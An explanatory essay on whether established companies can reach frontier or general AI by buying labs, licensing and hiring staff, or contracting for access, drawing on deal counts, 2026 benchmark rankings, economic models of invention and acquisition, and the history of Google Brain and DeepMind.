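# Build or buy: can a company reach advanced AI by acquiring it?

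## Four ways a company can obtain advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies and contracts define the term differently. Organizations trying to build AGI are called *labs*. Some labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent companies. Others are part of large, established technology companies, such as Google and Meta, that profit from existing products. Economists call such companies *incumbents*. For now, labs produce *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

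An established company that lacks a frontier model can try to build or buy one. Google bought DeepMind, a small London lab, in 2014, and established companies have since spent billions of dollars on startups, researchers and licenses. Whether such spending can get a company to AGI, or even to the frontier, depends on what the company gets for its money.

### What a lab combines

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which a training program adjusts gradually until the model performs well. Producing good weights takes four inputs.

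Compute means chips, data centers and the power to run them, which a company with enough money can buy or rent. Data includes text, code, images, exercises with checkable answers, and worked examples that labs pay experts to write. Technical know-how is what a company needs to know to turn compute and data into a good model. It includes the training code, the proportions of different data to use, and the long record of ideas that failed. Researchers publish some of this, but labs keep much of the rest private. The last input is people, the researchers and engineers who have this know-how and produce more of it.

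These inputs change hands in different ways. Chips can be bought and sold like other goods. Code and weights are files, which a new owner can copy. Know-how is partly written down and partly in the memory of employees, who can resign. Weights also become outdated quickly, because labs replace their best models every few months or sooner. A company that obtains weights without anyone who can train the next set will soon be behind again.

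### The four routes

A company can develop AI in-house. It recruits researchers through the ordinary job market, gives them compute and data, and owns whatever they make. It doesn't need a willing seller, but it has to build up its know-how from published research, its recruits' experience and its own mistakes.

A company can buy another company that already has a team and a technology. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a *Harvard Business Law Review* article on deals of this kind, breaks a company down into its assets, its people and its legal structure. The buyer takes on all three. When it buys the whole company only to get the engineers, the deal is called an *acquihire*. The buyer still gets the code, the patents and the legal entity, and every shareholder receives a share of the price.

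A company can hire another company's people without buying the company. In the simplest case, a researcher accepts a job offer, and the old employer keeps its code, weights and patents. In a *license-and-hire deal*, an incumbent hires a startup's key people and also pays the startup for a license to its technology. Hutchinson calls this a "pracquisition", short for "practically an acquisition". The incumbent does not gain control of the startup, and many of the licenses are non-exclusive, so in principle the startup can sell the same rights to others. Hutchinson doubts that this is worth much in practice, since a license loses most of its value without the founding engineers.

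Finally, a company can contract for access to another lab's models. Usually the company's software sends requests to the lab's computers and receives answers, while the weights stay with the lab. A contract can also give the company much more than this. Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl (2024), in *Acquiring AI Companies*, describe a January 2023 deal in which Microsoft committed $10 billion in cash and cloud credits to OpenAI in return for an exclusive license to use its models and a substantial stake in its profits. In their view, Microsoft got many of the benefits of owning OpenAI without a merger review.

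| Route | People | Code and weights | Patents | Legal control | Exclusivity | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop in-house | Ordinary recruits | The company makes its own | Its own | Full | Full | Other labs' unpublished know-how |
| Buy the company | All staff, until they resign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from licenses already sold | Nothing in law; in practice, anyone who quits |
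| Hire only | Those who accept | No | No | No | Over the recruits' working time only | The startup with all its property |
| License and hire | The key people | A right to use them | Only as far as the license goes | No | Often none | The startup, its other staff and its investors |
| Contract for access | No | Use of the model; weights usually stay put | No | No, at most a minority stake | Only if the contract grants it | The team and the ability to make the next model |

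Legal control is easy to undervalue. An owner can merge a lab with another team, redirect its research or stop it from serving competitors. A customer can do none of this, and a licensee can do it only with the staff who joined it from the lab. But an owner cannot stop staff from leaving, which is a serious limitation when the business is a lab.

### The counterfactual test

If a company buys a lab and has a frontier model some years later, the purchase may or may not have produced the model. The *counterfactual test* is whether the buyer would have reached the same capability as soon without the purchase. The evidence can only be indirect, such as what the buyer lacked on the day of the deal, what its existing teams were already working on, whether the lab's staff did the decisive work, and how long similar companies took when they bought nothing.

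Whether Google benefited from buying DeepMind is easily confused with the harder question of whether it needed the purchase to reach advanced AI. Corrigan and colleagues concede that nobody can know what would have happened without the deal, but they find it difficult to imagine that Google would have been better off. They may well be right, but Google could still have reached the same point without DeepMind, perhaps a year later or at greater expense.

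"Buying AGI" can mean two things. An incumbent that lacks AGI may buy a startup that has already invented it. Or the incumbent may buy a useful part, such as a team or a technique, and spend years combining it with its own compute, data and staff. In the second case, success has many causes, so the counterfactual test is hard to apply.

Google acquired useful parts when it bought DeepMind. Corrigan and colleagues report that, by the time of the sale, DeepMind had software that had taught itself to play seven Atari games, but the company had not yet released a product. The $650 million sale is therefore weak evidence of whether the owners of a working AGI would sell it, or at what price.

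### How often companies buy AI companies

In a November 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, Corrigan and colleagues counted 4,586 deals involving AI companies from 2014 to 2023 in which the buyer or the target had its headquarters in the United States. In 56% of them, an AI company bought a company that had nothing to do with AI, as when the ride-hailing company Uber bought Postmates, a food delivery business. Only 2,010 deals were purchases of AI companies. The annual number of these purchases grew much faster than the total, from 34 in 2014 to about 300 in 2023, with a peak of 445 in 2021.

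The 2,010 purchases involved 1,446 buyers, 82% of whom bought only one AI company. Twelve buyers made ten or more purchases. Apple made the most, with 30, followed by Microsoft with 21 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, with 18. Meta made 14 and Amazon 6. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made about 4% of the purchases. These four bought younger companies, on average 4.8 years after founding, compared with 7.4 years for other buyers. Corrigan and colleagues suggest that these incumbents may want to remove a threat early, or may understand AI well enough to spot promising startups sooner, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

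The report's executive summary does not match its body. It gives 4,354 deals instead of 4,586, and it puts Alphabet, with 23 purchases, ahead of Microsoft, with 18. In both, the yearly number of deals roughly doubles over the decade and Apple makes the most purchases, so those findings are probably right, but the exact counts are not very reliable.

Other limits matter more for the question of AGI. CSET relied on PitchBook, a commercial database, to decide which companies count as AI companies, and PitchBook's labels may favor firms that advertise their AI. CSET could not tell what kind of AI the acquired companies made, so the purchase of DeepMind counts the same as the purchase of a customer-service software maker. CSET also left out every deal for less than a whole company. That rule excludes Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI, and it would exclude the license-and-hire deals that began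 in 2024 even if the data ran that far. The count therefore covers the most traditional of the four routes and misses much of what incumbents have recently done instead.

### Which labs lead in late 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a convenient measure for judging whether a purchase brought a company to the frontier. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each model through the same tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of the more heavily weighted tests, AA-Briefcase, models do tasks from simulated business projects that run over several weeks. In another, FrontierCode 2.0, they change real open-source software and get credit only if a project's maintainer would accept the change.

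Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, scored 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in October. That test has a weight of 15%, so it contributed 6.9 of the model's 58 points. The index's tests are mainly in English and text, and Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not suit every use. A high score is a sign of broad ability, but it does not show whether a model is AGI under any definition.

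The scale changed repeatedly during 2026. In January, version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below because the best models had nearly mastered the old tests, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis revised the scale again in June, August, September (several times), October and November. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 on August 6, but the same model scored 51 on version 4.3 about a month later.

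| Model (lab) | Versions 4.1 and 4.1.1, July–August | Version 4.3, September | Version 5.0, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | 53 | 50 |

No fixed conversion can make scores from different versions of the index comparable. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from the end of September, showed Google's new model tied with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, under version 5, Google's model trailed by seven points. This may be partly because version 5 gave more weight to coding, where Google's models had a record of weak results. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect new tests as well as better models. Artificial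 Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. On the main index, it is safe to compare models scored on the same version.

On that basis, two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, narrowly led an incumbent, Google, going into December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, the highest of the 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, where the median was 40. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

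The ranking of the top models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

A lab's standing also depends on when it is measured. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 points on its index, as scaled at the time: Anthropic, OpenAI, the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z AI, Meta, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX. Google was not among them. In early September its best model ranked tenth, behind Meta's, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By the end of that month Google was back among the top three labs, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it first on October 28. Anyone using the index to judge whether buying DeepMind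 had succeeded would have reached quite different conclusions in early September and late October.

A comparison of the ranking with CSET's count shows no sign that frequent buyers end up in front. Apple and Microsoft, which bought the most AI companies up to 2023, were missing from July's group of six. Anthropic and OpenAI, first and second in November, are not among the twelve most frequent buyers. This is only weak evidence against buying, because a single well-chosen lab could matter more than thirty small purchases.

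## Who gains from inventing, selling and buying: the economic arguments

CSET's count shows how often companies bought AI startups, but not why buying one would be profitable. Economists have studied that question since the early 1960s, usually with manufacturers or drug makers in mind. Their models are simple, often with one incumbent, one newcomer and one invention. Conclusions about who will invent and who will sell differ between models, mainly because the models are based on different assumptions about how uncertain research is and whether an invention can be transferred.

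### Why an incumbent may have less reason to invent

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares how much two inventors would gain from the same invention, which makes an existing product cheaper to produce. One is a monopolist that already sells the product and has no possible challenger. The other is an outsider who licenses the invention to many competing firms for a royalty on each unit they sell. The monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent because part of its new profit only replaces its old profit, while the outsider has no old profit to lose. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

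Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist earns the most, 400, by selling 20 units at 80. An invention that cuts the cost to 10 lets it sell 45 units at 55 and earn 2,025, which is 1,625 more than before. An outsider with the same invention can charge competing firms a royalty of 45 per unit. They then sell 45 units at 55, and the outsider collects the whole 2,025. The outsider's incentive to invent is larger by 400, the monopolist's old profit. Arrow proves that the gap always equals the old profit when an invention is drastic, meaning so good that even a monopolist would charge less than the old cost of production.

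With a smaller invention, firms can threaten to go back to the old method. If the cost falls only from 60 to 50, they will pay a royalty of at most 10 per unit, and the outsider collects 400 on 40 units. The monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. The outsider's incentive is 78% higher than the monopolist's for the small invention, but only 25% higher for the large one. Arrow shows that, in general, a bigger invention widens the gap in money, up to the whole of the old profit, but narrows it in percentage terms.

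If AGI is worth many times what an incumbent earns today, the incumbent's existing profits barely weaken its incentive to build AGI. This replacement effect should matter more for earlier products, such as a chatbot that takes searches away from its own profitable search engine and brings in little new money.

Arrow's monopolist is also much safer than any AI incumbent, because in his model nobody else can invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own inventions, is closer to the competitive case. His proof covers only cheaper ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* argues that when a new product competes with the old one, a monopolist can gain more from inventing it than a newcomer would. The monopolist can set the prices of both products together, while the newcomer has to compete with the old product for customers.

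Arrow also saw an advantage for large companies in research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against failing to invent, because the insurance would weaken its efforts to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can absorb the failures itself. This advantage applies whether the company builds a lab or buys one.

### Why an incumbent may pay more than a startup could earn

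Arrow's monopolist loses nothing if it doesn't invent, but an AI incumbent may lose customers to a company that does. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its existing product and would earn 150 if it alone had a new technology. If a startup sells the technology instead, the two compete, and the incumbent earns 40 while the startup earns 60.

| What happens | Incumbent | Startup | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
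| Nobody invents | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Incumbent invents | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Startup invents and competes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Startup invents and sells for 85 | 65 | 85 | 150 |

The table leaves out the cost of research. If an incumbent expects no rival, it gains 50 from inventing, which is less than the startup's 60. Once the startup has the technology, however, the incumbent will earn 150 if it buys and 40 if it doesn't, so owning the invention is worth 110 to it. The startup will sell for anything above 60. Any price between 60 and 110 leaves both better off, and if they split the gain of 50 equally, the price is 85.

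Two rivals earn 100 between them, while a single owner earns 150, partly by charging customers more. The extra 50 comes from ending competition, and a competition authority may block the sale for that reason.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent would act on this difference before the technology was invented. As Reinganum (1984) summarizes their reasoning in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the incumbent gains more from additional research, so it patents the invention first and keeps its monopoly. This is *preemption*, getting hold of a technology partly to keep it from a rival. In the example, the incumbent would spend up to 110 to get the invention first, while the startup would spend no more than 60.

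Gilbert and Newbery assumed that research spending produces the invention with certainty. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such a race, even a tiny advantage lets the leader hold off its rival. Reinganum made success uncertain and got the opposite result. In her model, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Entry* (1999) explains why. If more research makes the invention arrive sooner, an incumbent that does more research also ends its existing profits sooner. AI research looks more like Reinganum's race, since no lab can guarantee a breakthrough by a given date.

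Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection, that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed nobody could sell a patent after winning it. If both sides in the example expect a sale at 85, the incumbent earns 150 if it wins the race, and keeps 65 if it loses and pays 85 for the patent. Winning is therefore worth 85 to the incumbent, the same as it is worth to the startup, and the two values are also equal at any other price they expect. The incumbent no longer has a special reason to outspend its rival, and the company that can invent more cheaply wins.

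An incumbent that trusts Salant's argument can leave the inventing to a better research team and buy the result. But it has to be confident that the team will sell and that no other buyer will buy it first. If either is in doubt, the incumbent's own research becomes more valuable.

### Startups that hope for a buyer

The prospect of a sale also changes what the startup will attempt. If the invention costs 70, a startup that expects to earn 60 by competing won't try. If it expects to sell for 85, it will try, and it makes 15. The incumbent ends up with 65 instead of its original 100, so it would have preferred that the startup not exist. But once the startup exists, refusing to buy it would leave the incumbent with only 40.

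*Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) extends this logic to newcomers that enter a market mainly so that the incumbent will buy them out. In the numerical example in Rasmusen's textbook chapter, a monopolist with no rivals makes a profit of 999. A newcomer could build capacity for 300, but competition would lower the price so much that it would take in only 299 after its other costs, a loss of 1 if it stayed independent. The two companies would take in 598 between them as rivals, but 1,424 if one owner held all the capacity. If they split the gain of 826 equally, the incumbent pays 712 (299 plus half the gain) for capacity that cost 300.

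Rasmusen argues that the incumbent can't credibly threaten never to buy, because once the newcomer has entered, fighting it costs the incumbent more than buying it. In his model, the newcomer also doesn't need to invent anything, and its product is no better than the incumbent's. In AI, this reasoning means a lab could be worth founding even if its models will never earn back what they cost. A high price for such a lab would be poor evidence of progress toward AGI.

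Rasmusen found that entering a market in order to be bought out works less well when there are several incumbents or several potential entrants. Buying one rival out of many does little to restore a monopoly, so no incumbent will pay much to do it. The AI industry has several labs near the frontier and several rich incumbents, which should discourage this kind of entry. But the incumbents also compete with one another, so one of them may pay a high price for a lab that could strengthen a competitor.

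In *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, Gans and Stern (2000) model an incumbent and a startup that both do research. If the startup succeeds, it can license its invention or sell itself. The incumbent can threaten to develop an imitation while they negotiate, which gives it a purely strategic reason to have a research lab. Suppose the lab in the earlier example could produce a passable copy, so competition would leave the incumbent with 70 and the startup with 30. The startup would now accept anything above 30, and the incumbent would pay at most 80. The halfway price falls from 85 to 55, so the lab saves the incumbent 30 without having invented anything.

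Gans and Stern also found that the expected price affects how much research the incumbent does. If the price is low enough, the incumbent treats the startup's research as a substitute for its own and does less when the startup does more. Economists had predicted the reverse for patent races without licensing, with each side working harder in response to the other. A low price encourages the incumbent to buy instead of build, but it can also leave the incumbent with nothing to buy. At a price of 55, the startup whose invention costs 70 won't attempt it.

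Selling is so attractive in this model that no startup ever enters the market to compete. *How Entrepreneurs Affect the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* quotes Gans and Stern's description of such entry as "something of an economic puzzle" unless the startup and the buyer have different information that they can't put into a contract.

In practice, some startups do compete with established companies. *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000) looked for the reasons in data on more than 100 startups. Startups were more likely to cooperate with established companies when they had firm control of their intellectual property, when they were backed by venture capitalists, who make bargaining easier, and when the other assets they needed to reach the market were relatively expensive to control.

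These findings suggest reasons for AI labs both to make deals with incumbents and to avoid them. Labs need extremely expensive data centers and often have venture investors, which should make deals common. But their unwritten know-how is hard to protect, which makes negotiating risky. The data also cover cooperation in general, including licenses and alliances. A lab that needs an incumbent's data centers can contract for them and stay independent.

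### What the buyer has to know, and who should own the lab

Arrow pointed out that buyers of knowledge can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. A buyer that must decide without seeing the information may offer the average value of similar information in the past, which is too little for an exceptional discovery and too much for a poor one.

A buyer can judge a finished AI model much more easily than research in progress, because it can test the model through paid access without seeing the weights. A lab may give away its best unpublished idea by explaining it, but if it doesn't explain the idea, the buyer has to take its value on trust. Arrow noted that employees also spread information when they change jobs. He added that individual talent probably matters much more to invention than the firm as an organization, which is a reason to hire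 people without buying their employer.

A company with its own researchers can better judge what it is buying. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) argued that a company's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it depends on what the company already knows. They called this ability *absorptive capacity*. Research spending therefore produces inventions and also makes other people's inventions easier to use. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognize valuable advances in it.

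Building and buying overlap because a company's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, depends on the expertise it already has. An incumbent with no AI researchers could pay for a lab but would struggle to choose a good one or integrate it. Incumbents with strong labs could do both, but they are also the most likely to have succeeded without the purchase. When one of them does well after buying a lab, it is particularly hard to tell whether the purchase made the difference.

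In *The Management of Innovation* (1994), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole asked who should own an invention when one party does the research and another will use the result. The two parties can't write a contract for an invention that doesn't exist yet. If the user will own it, the researchers gain little from success and try less hard, whereas owning it themselves would let them bargain for a share of its value. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose contribution matters more, but it won't always.

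Suppose a successful invention is worth 150. If the researchers own the invention, they succeed 60% of the time and split the value equally with the user, so the user can expect 45. If the user owns it, the researchers succeed only 40% of the time, but the user keeps everything and can expect 60. Researcher ownership therefore has the higher total expected value, 90 compared with 60. But a user with the stronger bargaining position will insist on ownership unless the researchers can pay the user at least 15 in advance, which a team without cash can't do.

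Outside investors can supply that cash to an AI lab. A well-financed lab can stay independent where a poor one has to sell, even if both do equally good research. The model also gives a buyer a reason for caution, since taking ownership may weaken the efforts that made the lab worth buying. The incumbent has a stronger case for owning the lab if the compute it supplies contributes more to success than the researchers' extra effort.

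### Buying a technology in order to shelve it

An incumbent can also gain by buying a technology it won't use. Suppose that launching the new technology costs 55. The incumbent would be left with 95 if it launched, less than the 100 it earns already. The startup could still make 5 by entering the market, which would reduce the incumbent's earnings to 40. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 60 for the technology to keep the startup out, and the startup will accept anything above 5.

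Rasmusen gives a similar rule for patents in a textbook chapter. An incumbent uses a new patent only if its revenue, minus the cost of launching it, at least equals the revenue from the old patent. Otherwise the incumbent spends more on research than the newcomer and, if it wins the patent, lets it "sleep". His example is the American Romanoff Caviar Company, which said in 1976 that it had developed a synthetic caviar at a quarter of the usual price but would hold it back unless the Soviet Union introduced one first. Rasmusen considers the story typical of sleeping patents because he doubts the claims of everyone involved.

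Better evidence comes from the drug industry. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) reports an estimate by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions there were "killer acquisitions", purchases meant to prevent future competition. That is enough to concern regulators, but more than nine in ten purchases had other motives. The estimate may not apply to AI, where products and research projects change much faster than drugs in development.

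A company may close a product it has bought because it wanted the team, not because it wanted to suppress the product. In 2010 Facebook bought Drop.io, a successful file-sharing startup, immediately shut down the service and gave the startup's chief executive a new job. Benkert and colleagues treat this as an acquihire, but they add that even an acquihire can be wasteful if the buyer hires a team partly to keep it from a rival that would have used it better.

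Shelving makes little sense for AGI itself. The incumbent's existing profits would have to exceed everything it could earn from AGI after launch costs. When several labs are close to the same capability, suppressing one only delays it until another lab gets there. An incumbent might more plausibly discontinue a lab's products, or drop research that threatens its main business, and reassign the researchers.

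### When the new technology replaces the old one

In the first version of the worked example, the old product survived alongside the new one. AGI might leave the incumbent with nothing comparable. Suppose instead that whoever owns the new technology earns 150 and the other company earns nothing. The startup gives up 150 if it sells, and the incumbent gains 150 if it buys, so they can agree only on a price of exactly 150, which leaves neither better off. In the first version, a sale created a gain of 50 by ending competition between the two products. Here it creates no gain because the products would not compete.

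The threat of a rival also changes the incumbent's reasons to invent. If it faces no rival, inventing is worth 50 to it and 150 to the startup, and the difference is the old profit of 100, as in Arrow's drastic case. If it expects the startup to succeed, it will lose that profit anyway, so inventing is worth 150 to the incumbent too and the replacement effect disappears. An incumbent that takes AGI seriously as a threat therefore has a strong reason to build it, but it shouldn't expect a bargain when buying a startup that has already built it.

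A sale can benefit both sides if the buyer adds something. If the incumbent's data centers raise the technology's earnings from 150 to 200, any price between the two leaves both better off. But the startup might be able to rent data centers that are just as good. If the rent is 20, it can earn 180 on its own, and the gain from a sale shrinks from 50 to 20. The gain is therefore larger when the buyer adds something the startup can't get by contract. Compute is valuable but fairly easy to rent, at least when chips aren't scarce. Private data, or an established product that would bring in customers quickly, might be harder to obtain without a merger.

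The gains from a sale are larger before the technology works. Suppose a lab has an even chance of success, so its invention is worth 75 on average. Founders with most of their wealth in the lab may prefer selling for a guaranteed 60. A large incumbent with many other projects can bear the risk, and would profit on average at any price below 75. A buyer may also be more optimistic than the founders, or the lab may run out of money. Most of these reasons to sell weaken as success gets closer. The economics therefore favors buying a promising team early, as Google did with DeepMind, over buying a working AGI.

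Payment is another obstacle to a late purchase. An incumbent can pay in cash or in its own shares. If AGI is about to make the incumbent's old business worthless, its shares are valuable mainly as a claim on the AGI it is buying, so the startup's owners would want nearly all of the combined company. Salant noted that once patents can be sold, there is no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy the newcomer's patent than to expect the newcomer to buy the incumbent's. By the same logic, a startup with AGI might buy an incumbent for its data centers and customers.

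Complete replacement is an extreme assumption. AGI could leave parts of an incumbent's business intact and raise demand for others, such as cloud computing. Several labs might also reach AGI at about the same time. The close scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in November 2026 suggest that this possibility deserves at least as much weight as a single winner. Competition between the labs would reduce what each could earn. A merger could again be profitable by reducing that competition, but the buyer of one lab would still face the others.

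### What forecasters expected

People who follow AI have used similar reasoning to predict where AGI will come from. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), which makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, took public questions from December 4 to 7, 2020. A user called Linch asked how likely the first "transformative AI", however the fund's managers defined it, was to come from a company that did not yet exist or had not yet raised a Series A, typically a startup's first large round of venture capital.

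A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, an AI researcher with a background in finance, gave new companies about a 40% chance of being first to develop transformative AI. The manager gave companies that already existed another 40%, and universities, national laboratories and others 20%. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the chance for new companies fell to perhaps 20%. The forecast counted a startup bought by a larger company as a new company only if the buyer would not have been first without the purchase. The manager thought a startup of this kind was probably the single most likely outcome, because big technology companies act like huge venture capital funds and have infrastructure that a startup on its own lacks.

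These were quick guesses, as Linch had requested, and nobody can score them yet. Still, Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring model in November 2026, was founded in 2021 and so counts as a new company under the question. It reached that position without being acquired. The manager was right that a startup would need large companies' infrastructure, but so far contracts have been enough to secure it.

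A more pessimistic argument is that training costs could force independent labs to close or find a buyer. If a single training run comes to cost $100 billion or more, a lab without a rich parent company will need enormous revenue, or investors who expect it soon. One disappointing model could scare those investors away.

tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, a blog post from the time when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was new, estimated the sums involved. Training GPT-4 had cost around $63 million. If growth continued at the same pace, a comparable step forward in 2028 would cost 300 times as much, or about $19 billion. A data center can do many such runs over its lifetime, so building one costs several times more than a single run: $152 billion to $304 billion. The lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow, and the higher one its entire capacity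 to borrow. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a 2028 training system at a similar $140 billion. By 2030 the figure would be $770 billion, which probably nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable by then.

High fixed costs have reduced the number of companies in other industries. tmychow points to chip manufacturing, where 26 companies could make advanced chips in the early 2000s and only three could in 2020. He predicts the same for AI if *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models with more compute, continue to hold until AGI. If progress comes to depend on separate research ideas instead, several labs may survive, each with its own specialty. Consolidation could happen without acquisitions, because labs can also fail, and tmychow expects most investments in frontier labs to become worthless.

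Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel predicted mergers in *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, apparently written in 2024. He counted about a dozen major AI companies and thought that only two or three might be left within two years. Anthropic might combine with Google, for example, or OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple. He argued that compute matters most. He wrote that competitors could copy any of OpenAI's algorithms within 6 to 12 months, and that the technology giants could easily take whatever smaller companies invented.

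The second half of this argument undercuts the first, because a large company that can copy a lab's ideas within a year has little reason to pay a high price for the lab. In Gans and Stern's terms, easy imitation makes a startup cheaper to buy but also makes buying it less necessary. Gietelink Oldenziel's premises therefore give at least as much reason to expect large companies to win by building as by buying. Buying makes more sense if saving a year is worth a great deal or if the know-how is harder to copy than he supposed.

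One commenter disputed the claim that cost would force labs to merge. The commenter expected labs to be deciding in two to three years whether to build systems for $200 billion or more. Investors would approve that much only after great success, which might make even $1 trillion plausible. A lab could then finance its own system or, if AI had disappointed, stop scaling for a while, and it would not have to merge in either case. Another commenter noted that training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time, so a company slightly behind the frontier can spend much less.

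The reply has held up better than the prediction. In 2026 at least seven labs with different owners were still at or near the frontier, rather than the predicted two or three. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained independent while paying for more and more compute. Costs could still exceed what investors will provide, especially if progress slows.

The reply also weakens the case for an incumbent to wait until rising costs force a lab to sell. A lab with excellent models can raise money elsewhere, so the labs under the most pressure to sell will tend to be those with disappointing models. They may still have researchers or techniques worth buying, but the new owner would have to do much of the remaining work. A small team with an important new idea and no data center is a more attractive target because it would need a partner quickly, although it too might prefer to rent computing power.

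## Google: one lab bought, one lab built

From 2014 to 2023 Google owned two leading AI labs. It had started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014. Both could use Google's money and chips, so they offer the closest thing to a comparison of building and buying within one company. The comparison is imperfect because Brain grew partly through a small purchase, Google funded most of DeepMind's growth, and people and ideas moved between the labs long before Google merged them.

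### Google Brain and DNNresearch

Jeff Dean, who had written much of Google's early software, started Brain with the researcher Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor working part-time at Google. They wanted to see how far *neural networks*, programs that learn from examples, would improve with more computing power than universities could afford. In 2012 they used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on images from 10 million YouTube videos. Part of the network learned to respond to cats, although none of the images had labels.

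That autumn Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had a more striking success with far less hardware. Their network won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They formed a company, DNNresearch, with no product and no other staff, and auctioned it. Google won with a bid of $44 million, ahead of Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, and announced the purchase in March 2013. The deal was purely an acquihire, at almost $15 million per person.

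Google still uses one of Hinton's ideas, *distillation*, to make its smaller and cheaper Flash models. Distillation transfers what a large model has learned to a smaller one. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation among leaders of Google's Gemini models, Oriol Vinyals recalls that Hinton had tried it out on a laptop. Vinyals and Dean then tested it at scale. They trained 50 models on 300 million images, with different models specializing in categories such as cars or wild animals, and then trained a single model to imitate them. That model was much more accurate than a single model trained on the images directly.

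Sutskever helped develop an influential method for machine translation at Brain, then left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. Hinton stayed until 2023. But Brain would have existed without them, and it hired most of its people through the ordinary job market. Vinyals was also considering another company, so Dean telephoned him, and he joined Brain.

### Why DeepMind sold

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, an aim few researchers admitted to at the time. Investors including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk gave the company tens of millions of dollars, but it had little revenue and its plans would eventually need far more money and compute. A startup in 2014 couldn't expect the billions that investors and cloud companies would offer AI labs a decade later, so a rich owner was the most dependable source of money and compute. Hassabis has said that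 selling let him concentrate on research instead of raising money. DeepMind's founders had an uncertain project and not enough cash to finish it, a position that economic theory associates with an early sale.

Facebook also wanted DeepMind, and *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK's DeepMind* (Preimesberger, 2014) describes a small bidding war that Google reportedly won. The founders used their bargaining power to ask for an ethics and safety board to oversee their technology, and a promise that Google would not use it for military purposes or surveillance. Google agreed, while Facebook reportedly would not accept such a board. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of Hassabis and DeepMind.

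Google sent its own researchers to inspect DeepMind. In the Gemini conversation, Dean describes flying to London, where he and Hinton sat through 13 half-hour talks in a row. Dean then asked to see the code, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who had reviewed nearly all of it, showed it to him. Few other companies could have sent researchers as accomplished as Dean and Hinton. Google had absorptive capacity because the lab it had built and the tiny company it had just bought helped it judge the next purchase.

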